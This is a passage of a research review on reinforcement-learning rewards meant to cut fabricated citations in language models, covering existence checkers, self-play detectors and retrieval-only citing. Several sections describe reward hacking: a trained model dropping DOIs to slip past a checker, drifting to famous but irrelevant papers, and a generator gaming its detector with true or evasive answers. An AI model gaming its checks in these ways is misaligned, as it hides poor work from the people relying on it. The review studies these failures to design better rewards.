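The improvement is unlikely to be luck. Thirty of the 40 questions had a higher average reward at step 750, which would happen about once in 900 experiments if training had no effect. The size of the effect is less certain. Goyal chose step 750 because it did best on the test questions, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. Goyal also trained each model only once under each schedule. The other checkpoints cut the fabrication rate by four to eight points, so a fair summary is a fall of four to nine points.

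A larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, did better without any training, fabricating 68.5% of its references on the same questions. Goyal couldn't afford to train it, so it is unknown whether an existence reward would help a larger model as much.

### Did the model game the checker?

Goyal looked for reward hacking, meaning ways to raise the score without doing the task better, and ran six checks. Four looked for obvious tricks:

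- **Recycling:** the five most common references made up 1.6% of the total both before and after training.
- **Duplicates:** the share of repeated references within an answer stayed near 10%.
- **Mismatched markers:** every citation number in the text had a matching entry in the list.
- **Stuffing:** no sentence carried four or more citations.

Before training, answers with a reward above zero averaged only 2.5 references, against 7.2 for all answers, so they had scored well by citing little. At step 750 they averaged 7.5, close to the overall average of 7.7. Goyal regards this as one of the two most decisive results in the audit, but only about 2% of the 160 answers had a positive reward at either stage, or roughly three answers before training and four after.

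The sixth check is more informative. Training reduced the share of answers in which every reference failed from 39% to 28%, but raised the share with a positive reward only from 1.9% to 2.5%.

None of the six checks deals with the largest change in the model's behavior, which is that the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, since an invented DOI can lead to the wrong paper. But dropping the DOI also makes the test easier. The checker rejects a reference to a real paper if the DOI is wrong, but if there is no DOI, it searches by title and accepts the reference. By leaving out the DOI, the model removes a metadata error without recalling any more real papers.

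This could account for much of the measured improvement. Across the test answers, the number of references with a DOI fell by about 450, and the number of verified references rose by 119. If about a quarter of those 450 had named real papers with wrong DOIs, dropping the DOIs would explain the whole gain. This is plausible because a wrong DOI was the most common error in the real references that Linardon and colleagues collected from GPT-4o. In Goyal's example, a question about irritable bowel syndrome, four of the untrained model's six rejected references failed because the DOI led elsewhere. Rerunning the checker on the untrained model's references with every DOI deleted would easily settle the matter.

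### What the reward favors

The calculations in this part are not Goyal's, but they follow directly from the reward. Suppose a model is considering a single reference that has probability *p* of passing the checker. Leaving aside the small deduction for uncited sentences, the expected reward is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

An answer with no references earns −1, so citing has a higher expected reward when 3*p* − 2 > −1, or when *p* is above 1/3. The deduction for uncited sentences raises this threshold to at most 37%.

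Goyal writes that the score of −1 for answers without references "removes the trivial exploit of citing nothing to avoid penalties". It does make the exploit less attractive. If these answers lost only the 0.1 for uncited sentences, citing would raise the reward only when more than about 63% of references passed. But a model whose references are usually fake still scores higher by citing nothing. Even at step 750, only 23.3% of this model's references passed, and its average reward was −1.31, lower than the −1 it would have earned by never citing anything.

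The model didn't learn to omit the reference list, since the number of references per answer hardly changed. This is probably because it rarely or never omitted the list during training, and GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that the model doesn't produce. A longer run, or a model that abstains more readily, might find the shortcut. Removing the incentive completely would require scoring an answer without references at −2.1 or less, as low as the worst possible list. But a model asked about a subject with no literature would then have no incentive to say so.

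The reward also favors short lists, because it averages over references. For a list, the expected reward is three times the average probability minus two, so adding any reference less certain than the current average lowers the score. Take a model that knows three papers and has a 90%, 60% and 50% chance of citing them correctly:

| References listed | Average probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
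| The surest one | 90% | +0.70 |
| The surest two | 75% | +0.25 |
| All three | 67% | 0.00 |

One real reference can earn the full +1, whereas nine real references and one fake can earn at most +0.7, though most readers would find the longer list more useful. The deduction for uncited sentences is too small to change this. It is never more than 0.1, and the model can avoid it by attaching its one reference to every sentence. The few answers from before training that had short lists and a positive reward had already benefited from this scoring. The incentive remains, although training at this scale did not make such answers common.

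Adding up the scores instead of averaging them would remove the preference for short lists. Each reference would then add 3*p* − 2 to the expected score, so the model should include any reference with a better than two-in-three chance of passing. But the model could also raise its score indefinitely by padding the list with famous papers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a compromise for a similar problem. When they rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were true, it learned to make fewer claims, so they added a separate bonus that grows slowly with the number of true claims. They also added one to the total number of claims when calculating the share, to avoid dividing by zero if an answer contains none. As a side effect, an answer whose only claim is true earns 0.5, and one with nine claims, all true, earns 0.9. The same changes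 would work for references.

### Real papers on the wrong subject

Goyal's reward does not depend on the question, so a model that attached the same real paper to every answer would earn the full reward. The audit found no case that extreme, but the trained model did shift towards famous sources, with mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rising from 68 to 89. This shift often helped. On an oncology question, for instance, the trained model cited landmark trials of immunotherapy.

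The move to famous papers did harm on a question about how cannabidiol (CBD), a compound found in cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The untrained model had cited a study on that subject. The trained model instead cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which are real but don't answer the question. This question had the largest fall in reward of the 40 in the test, so the move failed even by the checker's standard.

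Rewarding a model only for citing papers that exist will probably push it toward famous papers, because models remember those best. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and compared them with the real records. Accuracy rose steadily with a paper's citation count, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced records almost word for word. If only existence counts, the safest answer to a narrow question is a famous paper from the surrounding field. When a question has no relevant literature, Goyal's reward gives −1 for abstaining and up to +1 for citing a real paper about something else.

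Better models also cite real papers that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, found that nearly all the citations from two of three recent models existed. It used two language models to judge, from titles and abstracts, whether the existing papers supported the claims attached to them. One judge found that 15.9% of the citations pointed to the wrong paper, and the other found 10.6%. A reward based only on existence would have given these citations full credit.

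The obvious remedy is to reward relevance too, but relevance is much harder to check than existence. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage such answers, they added a bonus for answers that another language model preferred to the original model's. In their tests, training with the full reward raised the share of true claims by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of true claims by 23%.

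Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce those gains with Llama 3.1 8B and a tenth of the original training. In their version, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant, and the reward rose with the number of such claims because the relevance term had too little weight. The short training makes this a weak test of the method, but it does show that adding a relevance term isn't enough if irrelevant facts still increase the reward.

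Using a language model to judge relevance also brings back the inconsistency that the lookup was supposed to avoid. An answer key would be more reliable. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) rewards a model for citing only the retrieved laws in its prompt, and then for matching a list of the correct ones. This works for a legal question whose applicable laws are known. A request for literature rarely has a complete list of correct answers, and a reward based on a partial list would penalize a model for finding a good paper missing from the list.

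## The case for training against an opponent that adapts

In Goyal's experiment, the checker's rules stayed fixed while the model changed its behavior, most visibly by leaving out DOIs. A detector trained on a fixed set of fake citations has the opposite problem, because it improves while the fakes stay the same. Once it can spot all of them, further training does little to help it detect other kinds. The proposed remedy is to improve the source of fakes along with the detector, so that each new batch targets the detector's current mistakes.

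No published system appears to train a detector of fabricated academic references against an opponent that adapts, so the evidence for doing so comes from related tasks. An experiment on statute citations shows how quickly a model can learn to detect fakes from a source that doesn't change. Another experiment, on answers to factual questions, compares a fixed source of fakes with one that adapts.

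### Fixed fakes from Ukrainian court decisions

The statute experiment, Citation Grounding DPO, started from a graph of the laws that Ukrainian courts cite in their decisions. A program took 2,244 decisions from 2024, each with at least three different statute citations, and built one preference pair from each. The preferred text contained the real citations. The rejected text followed the same template but had one citation corrupted. The program chose at random among four methods of corruption, two of which turned out to do the same thing, so there were three types:

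| Corruption | Example, starting from Article 625 of the Civil Code | Approximate share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong article of the right code | Article 130 of the Civil Code | One quarter |
| Wrong code | Article 625 of the Criminal Code | One half |
| Nonexistent article | An article numbered between 9000 and 9999 | One quarter |

(The duplicated method was supposed to cite laws passed after the decision, but the program never looked at dates.)

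Three separate runs used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,795 of these pairs. On 224 other pairs, the trained models favored the real citation 99.7% of the time on average. Two models each got one pair wrong, and the third got none wrong. Accuracy passed 95% within the first 30 of 339 training steps.

This is less impressive than it looks, according to the experiment's own write-up. No Ukrainian code has an article numbered in the 9000s, so a model can reject those citations by the length of the number. A citation to the wrong code often clashes with the stock phrases around it. The model doesn't need to know which law governs the dispute in either case.

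Those two shortcuts cover about three quarters of the pairs. If the model had only guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 87.5%, so it must have found a cue there too. One likely cue is how often courts cite each article. They cite a few constantly and most rarely, so a replacement picked at random from the same code will usually be less familiar than the original. A model that always preferred the more familiar number would then be right most of the time without reading the case.

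The write-up proposes harder corruptions, such as a neighboring article from the same chapter or a provision repealed before the decision, and a test in which the model writes its own text. Without that test, the 99.7% is not evidence that the trained model would fabricate fewer citations. The labels also depend on the graph, so real statutes missing from it are labeled as fakes.

Most datasets of fake academic references are also fixed. *CiteAudit* altered the titles in 1,000 real references, the author names in another 1,000 and other details in 500 more. It kept every entry in a valid format so that no detector could succeed by spotting broken formatting. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) used a language model to create 2,450 test citations by making controlled changes to real references. They also collected 957 real-world fabrications from rejected conference submissions.

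These datasets are meant for testing detectors, and a detector trained on them might learn shortcuts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) contains 14 types of fake that vary widely in difficulty. Most of the language models it tested caught nearly every easy fake, such as an invented venue or placeholder authors, but struggled with titles that were a word or two off and with author lists taken from other papers. Much of the training on an even mix of types would therefore go to fakes that the detector already catches.

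### Two copies of one model

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector's performance to determine which fake answers the detector receives next. The method starts with two copies of the same small language model. One becomes the detector, which reads a question, some source passages and an answer, and judges whether the passages support the answer. The other becomes a generator, which writes plausible answers that contradict the passages or add claims they don't contain.

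This system trains a detector of unsupported claims, not a model that writes references, and the detector never has to determine whether a cited work exists. In scholarly writing, the closest equivalent to an unsupported claim is an unsupported citation.

Training alternates between the two copies:

1. The researchers give the detector a start, either by fine-tuning it on human-labeled examples or by training it on a small set of written reasoning that led to correct verdicts.
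2. They freeze the detector and train the generator with GRPO, using the detector's verdicts to calculate the reward. The questions come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.
3. They freeze the generator, have it write a new batch of false answers, and keep those that the current detector catches sometimes but not always. They add faithful answers to balance the set.
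4. They train the detector with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts, and return to step 2.

The researchers generate the faithful answers by telling the untrained base model to stick to the passages, then filter them against the known solutions. HotpotQA supplies correct answers, but they are usually a few words long. A detector trained on those could have learned to treat short answers as true and long ones as false, a shortcut much like the one in the statute experiment.

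### A reward for fakes that are hard but not impossible

To score an answer, the system runs the detector on it ten times. If *c* is the number of runs in which the detector flags the answer, the generator's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is trivial}\\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0\\ 1 - \dfrac{c}{10} & \text{if } c \geq 1 \end{cases}$$

An answer earns 0.9 if it is caught once and nothing if it is caught every time. It also earns nothing if it is never caught, whereas in the standard formula for adversarial training, a fake that always succeeds would be ideal.

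There are two good reasons for the departure. First, the detector also learns through GRPO, from eight verdicts on each answer, so it learns nothing from an answer if all eight are wrong. Second, an answer that the detector never flags may be true.

The reward's effect is easiest to see as an average. If the detector catches a particular fake with probability *q* on each run, the expected reward is

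$$(1-q) - (1-q)^{10}$$

The generator's average reward is highest, at about 0.70, when the detector catches the fake roughly 23% of the time. The average is 0.09 for a fake caught 1% of the time and 0.50 for one caught half the time. The generator therefore does best by writing fakes that usually get past the detector but are sometimes caught.

### How the generator cheated

The simplest way for the generator to get an answer past the detector is to make the answer true. Giving zero reward when *c* = 0 would remove this incentive if the detector were perfect, because a perfect detector never flags a faithful answer. But real detectors raise false alarms, and a faithful answer that the detector wrongly flags 20% of the time has an expected reward of 0.69, almost the maximum. The generator could therefore get nearly as much reward by finding true statements that look suspicious as by inventing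 subtle falsehoods.

Yang and colleagues blocked this with two conditions, which they call gates. The correct answer must not appear in the generator's text, even under an alias or abbreviation, and the text must introduce new entities. A language model checks for aliases.

The generator also evaded the detector by writing trivial answers that avoid the question. In an example from the paper, a question asks for the year in which an English chemist died. An evasive answer names the chemist, William Crookes, and says he was active in the mid-19th century, but gives no year of death, so there is no wrong year for the detector to find. An answer that puts his death in 1905 is false but counts as a proper attempt. Another language model identifies evasive answers, and the generator loses a point for each one.

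To find out how much these defenses matter, Yang and colleagues removed them and had the generator answer 500 questions. They then checked ten answers from each version by hand:

| Version | False answers among the ten checked | Answers with a positive reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 91 of 500 | 0.288 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 | 277 of 500 | 0.333 |
| No gates | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |
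| Neither | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |

Without the gates, the generator stopped producing false answers and still got a perfect score. Even in samples of ten, the difference between nine and zero is very unlikely to be chance. The difference between nine and seven could easily be, so the hand check provides little evidence about the penalty for trivial answers.

The perfect score is odd, though, because no answer can earn more than 0.9 when the detector runs ten times and answers it never catches score zero. The versions without gates presumably lacked that rule too, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of the gates alone.

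The table also shows drawbacks of the full system. Only 18% of its answers were useful for training the detector. At that rate, collecting 5,000 usable fakes would take about 27,000 answers and 270,000 detector verdicts. The fakes also weren't especially hard to detect. An average reward of 0.288 means the detector caught the retained answers about seven times in ten, far more often than the 23% at which the reward peaks. The estimate of nine out of ten is also imprecise, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Any faithful answers that end up in the set of fakes train the detector to raise false alarms.

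### Results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported claims in language models' answers, summaries and descriptions of data. Its main measure, F1, combines recall (the share of unsupported texts that the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). These are the averages over the three tasks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 detector that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, with GPT-4o for comparison:

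| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.1 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 83.1 | 68.3 | 74.5 |

Self-play improved the detector more than reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's human labels did, which is the best result for this approach. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the third round added only half a point. The detector matched GPT-4o, but that model is from 2024, so the result is less impressive now than it sounds.

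The gain came from catching more unsupported claims, but precision fell somewhat. False alarms rose from roughly 15 to 21 for every 100 unsupported texts, though this is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages over three tasks. In a detector of fabricated references, each false alarm would be a real paper labeled as fake.

A detector that skips the written reasoning and learns directly from RAGTruth's labels did better than any of these. One round of self-play raised the Qwen version's score from 78.9 to 80.5, and the equivalent detector based on Llama 3.1 8B went from 77.3 to 78.4. Self-play therefore helped even a detector with good human labels, but only by one or two points, and the labels mattered more than the opponent.

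### Does the opponent need to adapt?

The improvement over several rounds could have come from extra training alone. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran the same amount of reinforcement learning with a generator that never changed. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 detector and a second benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 tests of whether a source supports a text. The scores are F1 averaged over supported and unsupported texts, and then over the 11 tests:

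| Stage | Adapting generator | Fixed generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Round 2 | 84.4 | 73.6 |

Adaptation made little difference in the first round. The detector trained against an adapting generator did better than the one trained against a fixed generator on five tests, worse on four and equally well on two. By the second round, it did better on ten tests and equally well on the other, and the detector trained against the fixed generator was almost nine points worse than before reinforcement learning began.

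The detector's score fell by nearly ten points when it trained against fixed fakes, a stronger effect than the argument for adaptation implies. On a test built from news summaries, for example, it fell from 62.3 after the first round to 52.0 after the second. If the fakes had merely become easy, the detector would have earned the same reward for every verdict and stopped learning, so its score should have levelled off. The fall suggests that it learned habits that worked against one generator and failed elsewhere.

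The comparison has two weaknesses. It gives only one score for each condition, so it doesn't show whether a second run with the fixed generator would collapse in the same way. The fixed generator was also an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, a weak source of fakes. A large fixed collection, made by several models and by people, might have stayed useful for much longer. The experiment supports replacing stale fakes, but it doesn't show that the replacements have to come from a generator trained against the detector.

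Self-play did not produce the best detector on this benchmark either. FaithLens, a specialized detector that learned partly from a much larger model's reasoning, scored 86.4, and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. Self-play's advantage is that it doesn't need a larger model to learn from.

### The same loop with references

The following example is an illustration of how the loop could work for bibliographic references, not a description of an existing system. Suppose that a generator writes the fabricated reference to "AI for language learning" that Sakai and colleagues traced. A detector with no access to search reads it ten times, and each time judges whether the work exists. Under Yang and colleagues' reward, these are some of the possible outcomes:

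| Times the detector calls it fake | Generator's reward | Used to train the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | No |

If the detector catches a fake reference in three of ten attempts, it has some ability to recognize the fake, and training can reinforce those correct verdicts. If it never catches the fake, there are no correct verdicts to reinforce, and if it catches it all ten times, it has nothing left to learn from that reference.

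Suppose instead that the generator recalls a real but obscure paper, and the detector labels it fake three times out of ten. The generator again earns a reward of 0.7, so it learns to cite obscure real papers. The paper enters the training set labeled as fake, and the detector loses reward for each of its seven correct verdicts. The loop therefore needs to confirm that a reference is fake before calculating any reward.

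The obvious way to check that an invented reference is fake is to search several bibliographic indexes. Kim and colleagues needed such a check when they asked GPT-5.1 to invent references for their dataset, because about 12% of the results were so close to real papers that they had to be discarded. Their filter removed a reference if its title was at least 85% similar to that of a real paper and the two author lists overlapped by at least half. A later audit still found that 27 of the supposed fakes in one part of the dataset, roughly 4%, were real papers.

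That filter would also be too lenient for training a detector of fabricated citations. A reference with a real paper's exact title but entirely invented authors would pass as a fake, although its error is in the metadata. A stricter filter would reject any reference whose title matches a real work, whatever authors it lists.

Training would test the gate more severely than building a dataset does. Kim and colleagues' 12% came from a model that had been given instructions and got no reward for reproducing real papers. A generator under training would be rewarded for every real work that the indexes lack, such as an old book chapter or a conference paper in a minor language, and over thousands of steps it could learn to produce more of them. Someone would have to check a sample of the rewarded references by hand in every round.

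### What a detector could learn about references

Even with a reliable gate, self-play may work less well for references than for answers. In Yang and colleagues' system, the detector is given the source passages, so it can see when a false claim contradicts them or lacks support in them. A fabricated reference often shows neither sign, and a detector without search can rely only on its memory of the literature.

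Kim and colleagues' hardest cases are hard because a model can't notice that a paper has the wrong authors unless it recalls the right ones, and training on fake citations doesn't supply that knowledge. As the generator improved, it would probably produce more such cases, and the detector might learn to treat every paper it doesn't recall as suspect. That would raise false alarms most for new and obscure work.

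A detector with access to search has much less to learn, because an invented title fails a lookup however convincing it sounds. The generator could still succeed by exploiting gaps in the indexes or loose rules for matching titles. An adaptive opponent might therefore be more useful for finding flaws in a checker than for training a detector. For example, it might reveal that Goyal's formula tolerates small changes to a long title, and a developer could then tighten the rule.

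Unsupported citations fit the method better, since the detector can compare the claim with the cited work. A detector could train first on the hand-distorted sentences in Liu and colleagues' VeriCite. A generator could then write new distortions of the kinds the detector still missed. The gate would have to confirm that each distorted sentence misrepresents its source, which is harder than looking up a title.

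Any such system would also leave its developers with a model trained to write convincing fakes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their generator to produce falsehoods that are hard to detect, and they intend it only for use inside the training loop. In their documentation, Kim and colleagues advise against using their dataset to train hallucination generators at all. A model that reliably gets fabricated citations past a detector would be useful to anyone producing fraudulent papers.

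A better detector also doesn't by itself change how another model writes. To reduce fabricated or unsupported citations, a developer would have to use the detector to filter finished text or to reward the model that writes it. Yang and colleagues measured only how well the detector judges text, so their method's effect on a writing model's citations is untested.

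## The case for citing only what the model has retrieved

Rewarding a model for citing real references relies on its memory, and a detector without search access also relies on memory. In a third approach, the model searches a bibliographic index instead of recalling references, and it can cite only the records it finds. Software can then copy the title, authors and year from the record the model selects. If the index contains only real works, the model can't fabricate a citation, however little it knows about the field. It can still miss the right paper or pick the wrong one, so supporters of this approach train models to search and select.

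### A search task with one right answer

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, trained a small model this way. They took passages with a single citation from papers at five computer science conferences and blanked out the citation. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, reads the passage and tries to identify the cited paper. It gets no list of candidates, but it can search Semantic Scholar in three ways, open a paper or look for a phrase in one. The attempt ends when the model selects a paper from its search results or has taken five actions, including invalid commands. The software leaves the paper containing the passage out of the results, so the model can't copy the answer from that paper's bibliography.

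Training used GRPO on 350 passages from 2024. The model made eight attempts at each passage and earned 1 for selecting the cited paper and 0 for anything else. It took about six and a half hours on four graphics processors to reach the version that Choi and colleagues tested. The test had 299 passages from 2025, and none of the papers they cited appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%, a gain of 10.4 points with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 14.5. (A smaller test on biomedical papers showed a similar gain.)

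For comparison, a script that searched for the first eight significant words of the passage and took the top result scored 35.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7%, and Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 72.0% without special training. As in Goyal's experiment, a larger model beat a smaller, specially trained one.

The 49.4% and 59.8% figures don't measure fabrication. The selection rule prevented the model from inventing papers both before and after training, so training only improved how often it found the paper cited in the passage. Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose cited paper appeared in the top 20 results for at least one simple query, so accuracy on ordinary passages would probably be lower. They didn't compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on successful searches, so a simpler method might have worked just as well.

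### Finding the paper and choosing it

The model can fail because the cited paper never appears in its search results, or because the paper appears and the model chooses another. Overall accuracy is the product of the two success rates:

| Model | Cited paper appeared in results | Model chose it when it appeared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
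| AttriCite | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

Most of the gain came from better searching. Accuracy would have reached 57.4% if only the search had improved, and 51.4% if only the selection from the results had improved. Finding the paper is also still the larger problem. After training, the cited paper never appeared in the results for 31.9% of passages, and for another 8.4% it appeared but the model didn't choose it.

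One test passage says that a "single direction" inside a language model controls whether it refuses a harmful request. The untrained model ended up searching for work on the psychology of decision-making and chose an unrelated paper. The trained model kept the distinctive words in its query and found the source immediately. In another case, both models found two papers about different methods named AdaFuse, but only the trained model chose the right one for the passage. Both models failed on a passage about FlashAttention, a technique for saving memory, because they chose the original paper when the author had cited its sequel.

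Because searching is the weak point, Choi and colleagues tried rewarding it directly, with a bonus of 0.1 whenever the cited paper appeared in the search results. With 350 training passages, the bonus lowered accuracy to 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, the model scored 58.3% with the bonus and 59.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the bonus, the larger training set didn't improve accuracy at all, although other settings changed too. The researchers appear to have trained each version only once, so some of the difference at 350 passages may be luck.

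The reward has the same flaw as TruthRL's two-way reward. Choosing a wrong paper and choosing none both earn 0, so the reward encourages the model to always choose a paper. In a writing assistant, this would produce citations to real papers that don't fit the sentence.

The answer key is also imperfect. When reviewers examined 100 of the test passages, they judged that the cited paper directly supported the claim in 68 and only gave background in 20. For 15 passages, they could think of another paper that would have fitted. The reward gives no credit for those alternatives but full credit for repeating an author's poor choice, so it trains a model to cite as authors do, even when the cited paper doesn't support the claim.

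### Search alone does not prevent invention

Unlike AttriCite, most commercial chatbots with search read the results and then write an answer, including its web addresses, one piece of text at a time. Nothing in that process guarantees that an address in the answer came from the results.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often such addresses are fake. They took answers to 100 research questions from ten systems made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tested each address. If a page didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified an address with an archived copy as a page that had gone offline, and one without a copy as fabricated. (The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, although the paper's abstract gives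 53,090.)

The fabrication rate ranged from 3.0% of addresses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research mode fabricated only 3.5%, so long reports don't necessarily have high fabrication rates. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its system to addresses it has visited, while Gemini may blend parts of several addresses into a new one. Neither company has published enough detail to check this. If they are right, the comparison supports citing only what the model has retrieved, because both systems search but only OpenAI's would be limited to what it found.

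None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's other models had an archived copy. A search engine with an outdated index should return some pages that once existed, so these models probably made up the dead addresses. However, each model gave only about 300 to 400 addresses, and fewer than 40 of those were dead.

The rates are uncertain because the archive is incomplete. A real page that went offline before the archive copied it counts as fabricated, which raises the estimates. But Rao and colleagues didn't count pages that blocked their program, some of which may not exist. The systems date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably fabricate less, judging by the July 2026 test of medical questions, although that test counted studies instead of web addresses.

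Rao and colleagues also tested a correction step. They gave three models a program that reports whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy. The models answered 435 questions from experts in many fields and could use the program to check and replace their links before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

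Those final figures somewhat understate the share of dead links. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that proportion holds for each model, the true share of dead links is about 1% to 3%, still a large improvement for GPT-5.1. The step also needs a capable model. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the checks but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work.

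### Penalties for citing anything outside the search log

A developer can also let the model write its own references and penalize it for any it didn't retrieve. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained two models this way, one that writes peer reviews of computer science papers and one that writes authors' replies. Both started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and could search a local index of 593,092 arXiv papers.

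After each attempt, a program compares the reference list with the log of search results. A reference passes only if its title and arXiv identifier match a record in the log. If a single reference fails, the whole review loses a point. Su and colleagues defend this strict rule by arguing that one invented source is enough to discredit a review.

Most of the other rules target ways of earning the reward without inventing anything:

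| What the program checks | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Do the citations in the text match the reference list? | +1 if they match exactly, −1 if not |
| Does the list contain duplicates? | −0.6 |
| Are the references out of numerical order? | −0.3 |
| Does the text cite its sources more than 3.5 times each on average? | A deduction |
| Did the model search once or twice? | +1 if so, −1 for no search, −0.6 for too many steps |

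The reward also limits the number of different references, usually to between two and five. Without such rules, a model could attach one retrieved paper to every sentence, list it several times, or delay writing the review by continuing to search. Goyal's reward allowed the first of these.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, took a similar precaution when training search agents. Their program reads at most 20 of the web pages an answer cites, so that an agent can't raise its score by citing a huge number. These limits show what designers expect a model to exploit, but they aren't evidence that a model did so. They can also be too strict, because a review that needs eight sources would break the usual limit of five.

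The penalty for unretrieved references seems to have worked. The reviewing model's average score rose from −0.82 to 0.86, where 1 appears to mean that every reference in a review was in the log and −1 that at least one was not. If so, the share of reviews with no unretrieved references rose from about 9% to 93%. The model learned the formatting and search rules within 100 training steps, but this score improved slowly for most of the run.

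Su and colleagues call this measure "hallucination", which is misleading because a model gets the same penalty for correctly citing a famous paper from memory as for inventing a paper. GPT-5.2 averaged −0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged −0.78, but we can't tell from those scores how many of their references were fabricated, and the scores may mostly reflect real papers that the models didn't look up. Even after training, Su and colleagues still saw occasional fabricated citations and misattributed claims. AttriCite's selection rule prevents the model from fabricating citations, while a penalty only makes fabrication less likely.

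### Rewarding support for each claim

A retrieved paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, included support in the reward for an 8-billion-parameter research assistant. Each search result the model retrieves has an identifier, and the model attaches these identifiers to the claims in its answer. The citation reward is

$$r = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,V$$

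where *V* is the share of cited identifiers that belong to something the model retrieved. The other term averages a score over all the claims in the answer. To calculate it, a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges whether the cited text supports the claim (*s* = 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none) and whether it is relevant (*p* = 1 or 0). The claim's score is 2*sp*/(*s* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0:

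| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Cites relevant text that fully supports it | 1 |
| Cites relevant text that partly supports it | 0.67 |
| Cites text that is irrelevant or gives no support | 0 |
| Has no citation and doesn't need one | 1 |
| Has no citation but needs one | 0 |

Suppose an answer makes ten claims that need support and cites a different source for each. If all ten sources are real and fully support their claims, the reward is 1. If the model invents one identifier, the reward falls to 0.90, assuming that the judge finds no support where there is no text. If the model leaves that claim uncited instead, the reward is 0.94. The extra penalty for inventing a source is therefore only 0.04, far smaller than Su and colleagues' full point. An answer whose ten citations are all real but support nothing still earns 0.4.

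There is little evidence that this reward made a difference. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 training steps. When they split one training run in two and continued one version with the reward and the other without it, both performed about equally well. Most of the improvement came from another part of the overall reward, a list of grading criteria that a language model wrote for each question and revised during training. The revised criteria could also catch tricks such as copying passages word for word from sources, which guarantees that the copied sentences have perfect support.

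Zhang and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for rewarding support. Their questions require an agent to work out a chain of facts before it can give a short final answer. One version of their 30-billion-parameter agent earned a reward only for correct final answers. Another earned extra for each fact that its cited pages supported, provided that the fact connected to the answer. Zhang and colleagues then compared them on questions that all versions could answer, which involved about ten facts each:

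| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Reward for the answer and supported facts | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the citations worse, apparently because the agent learned to guess from a few clues without checking the rest. The extra reward reversed this and also helped the agent find answers, raising its score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, from 18.9% to 24.8% when it had room for long searches. The improvement in supported facts is less surprising, since that measure is nearly the same as the reward. The language model that judged support agreed with a human check in 95.1% of 164 cases.

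This method requires a list of the facts an answer should contain. Zhang and colleagues could make one because they trained on artificial questions built from chains of facts. A request for a literature review has no such list, so the reward has to rely on a judge's opinion of each claim, as DR Tulu's does.

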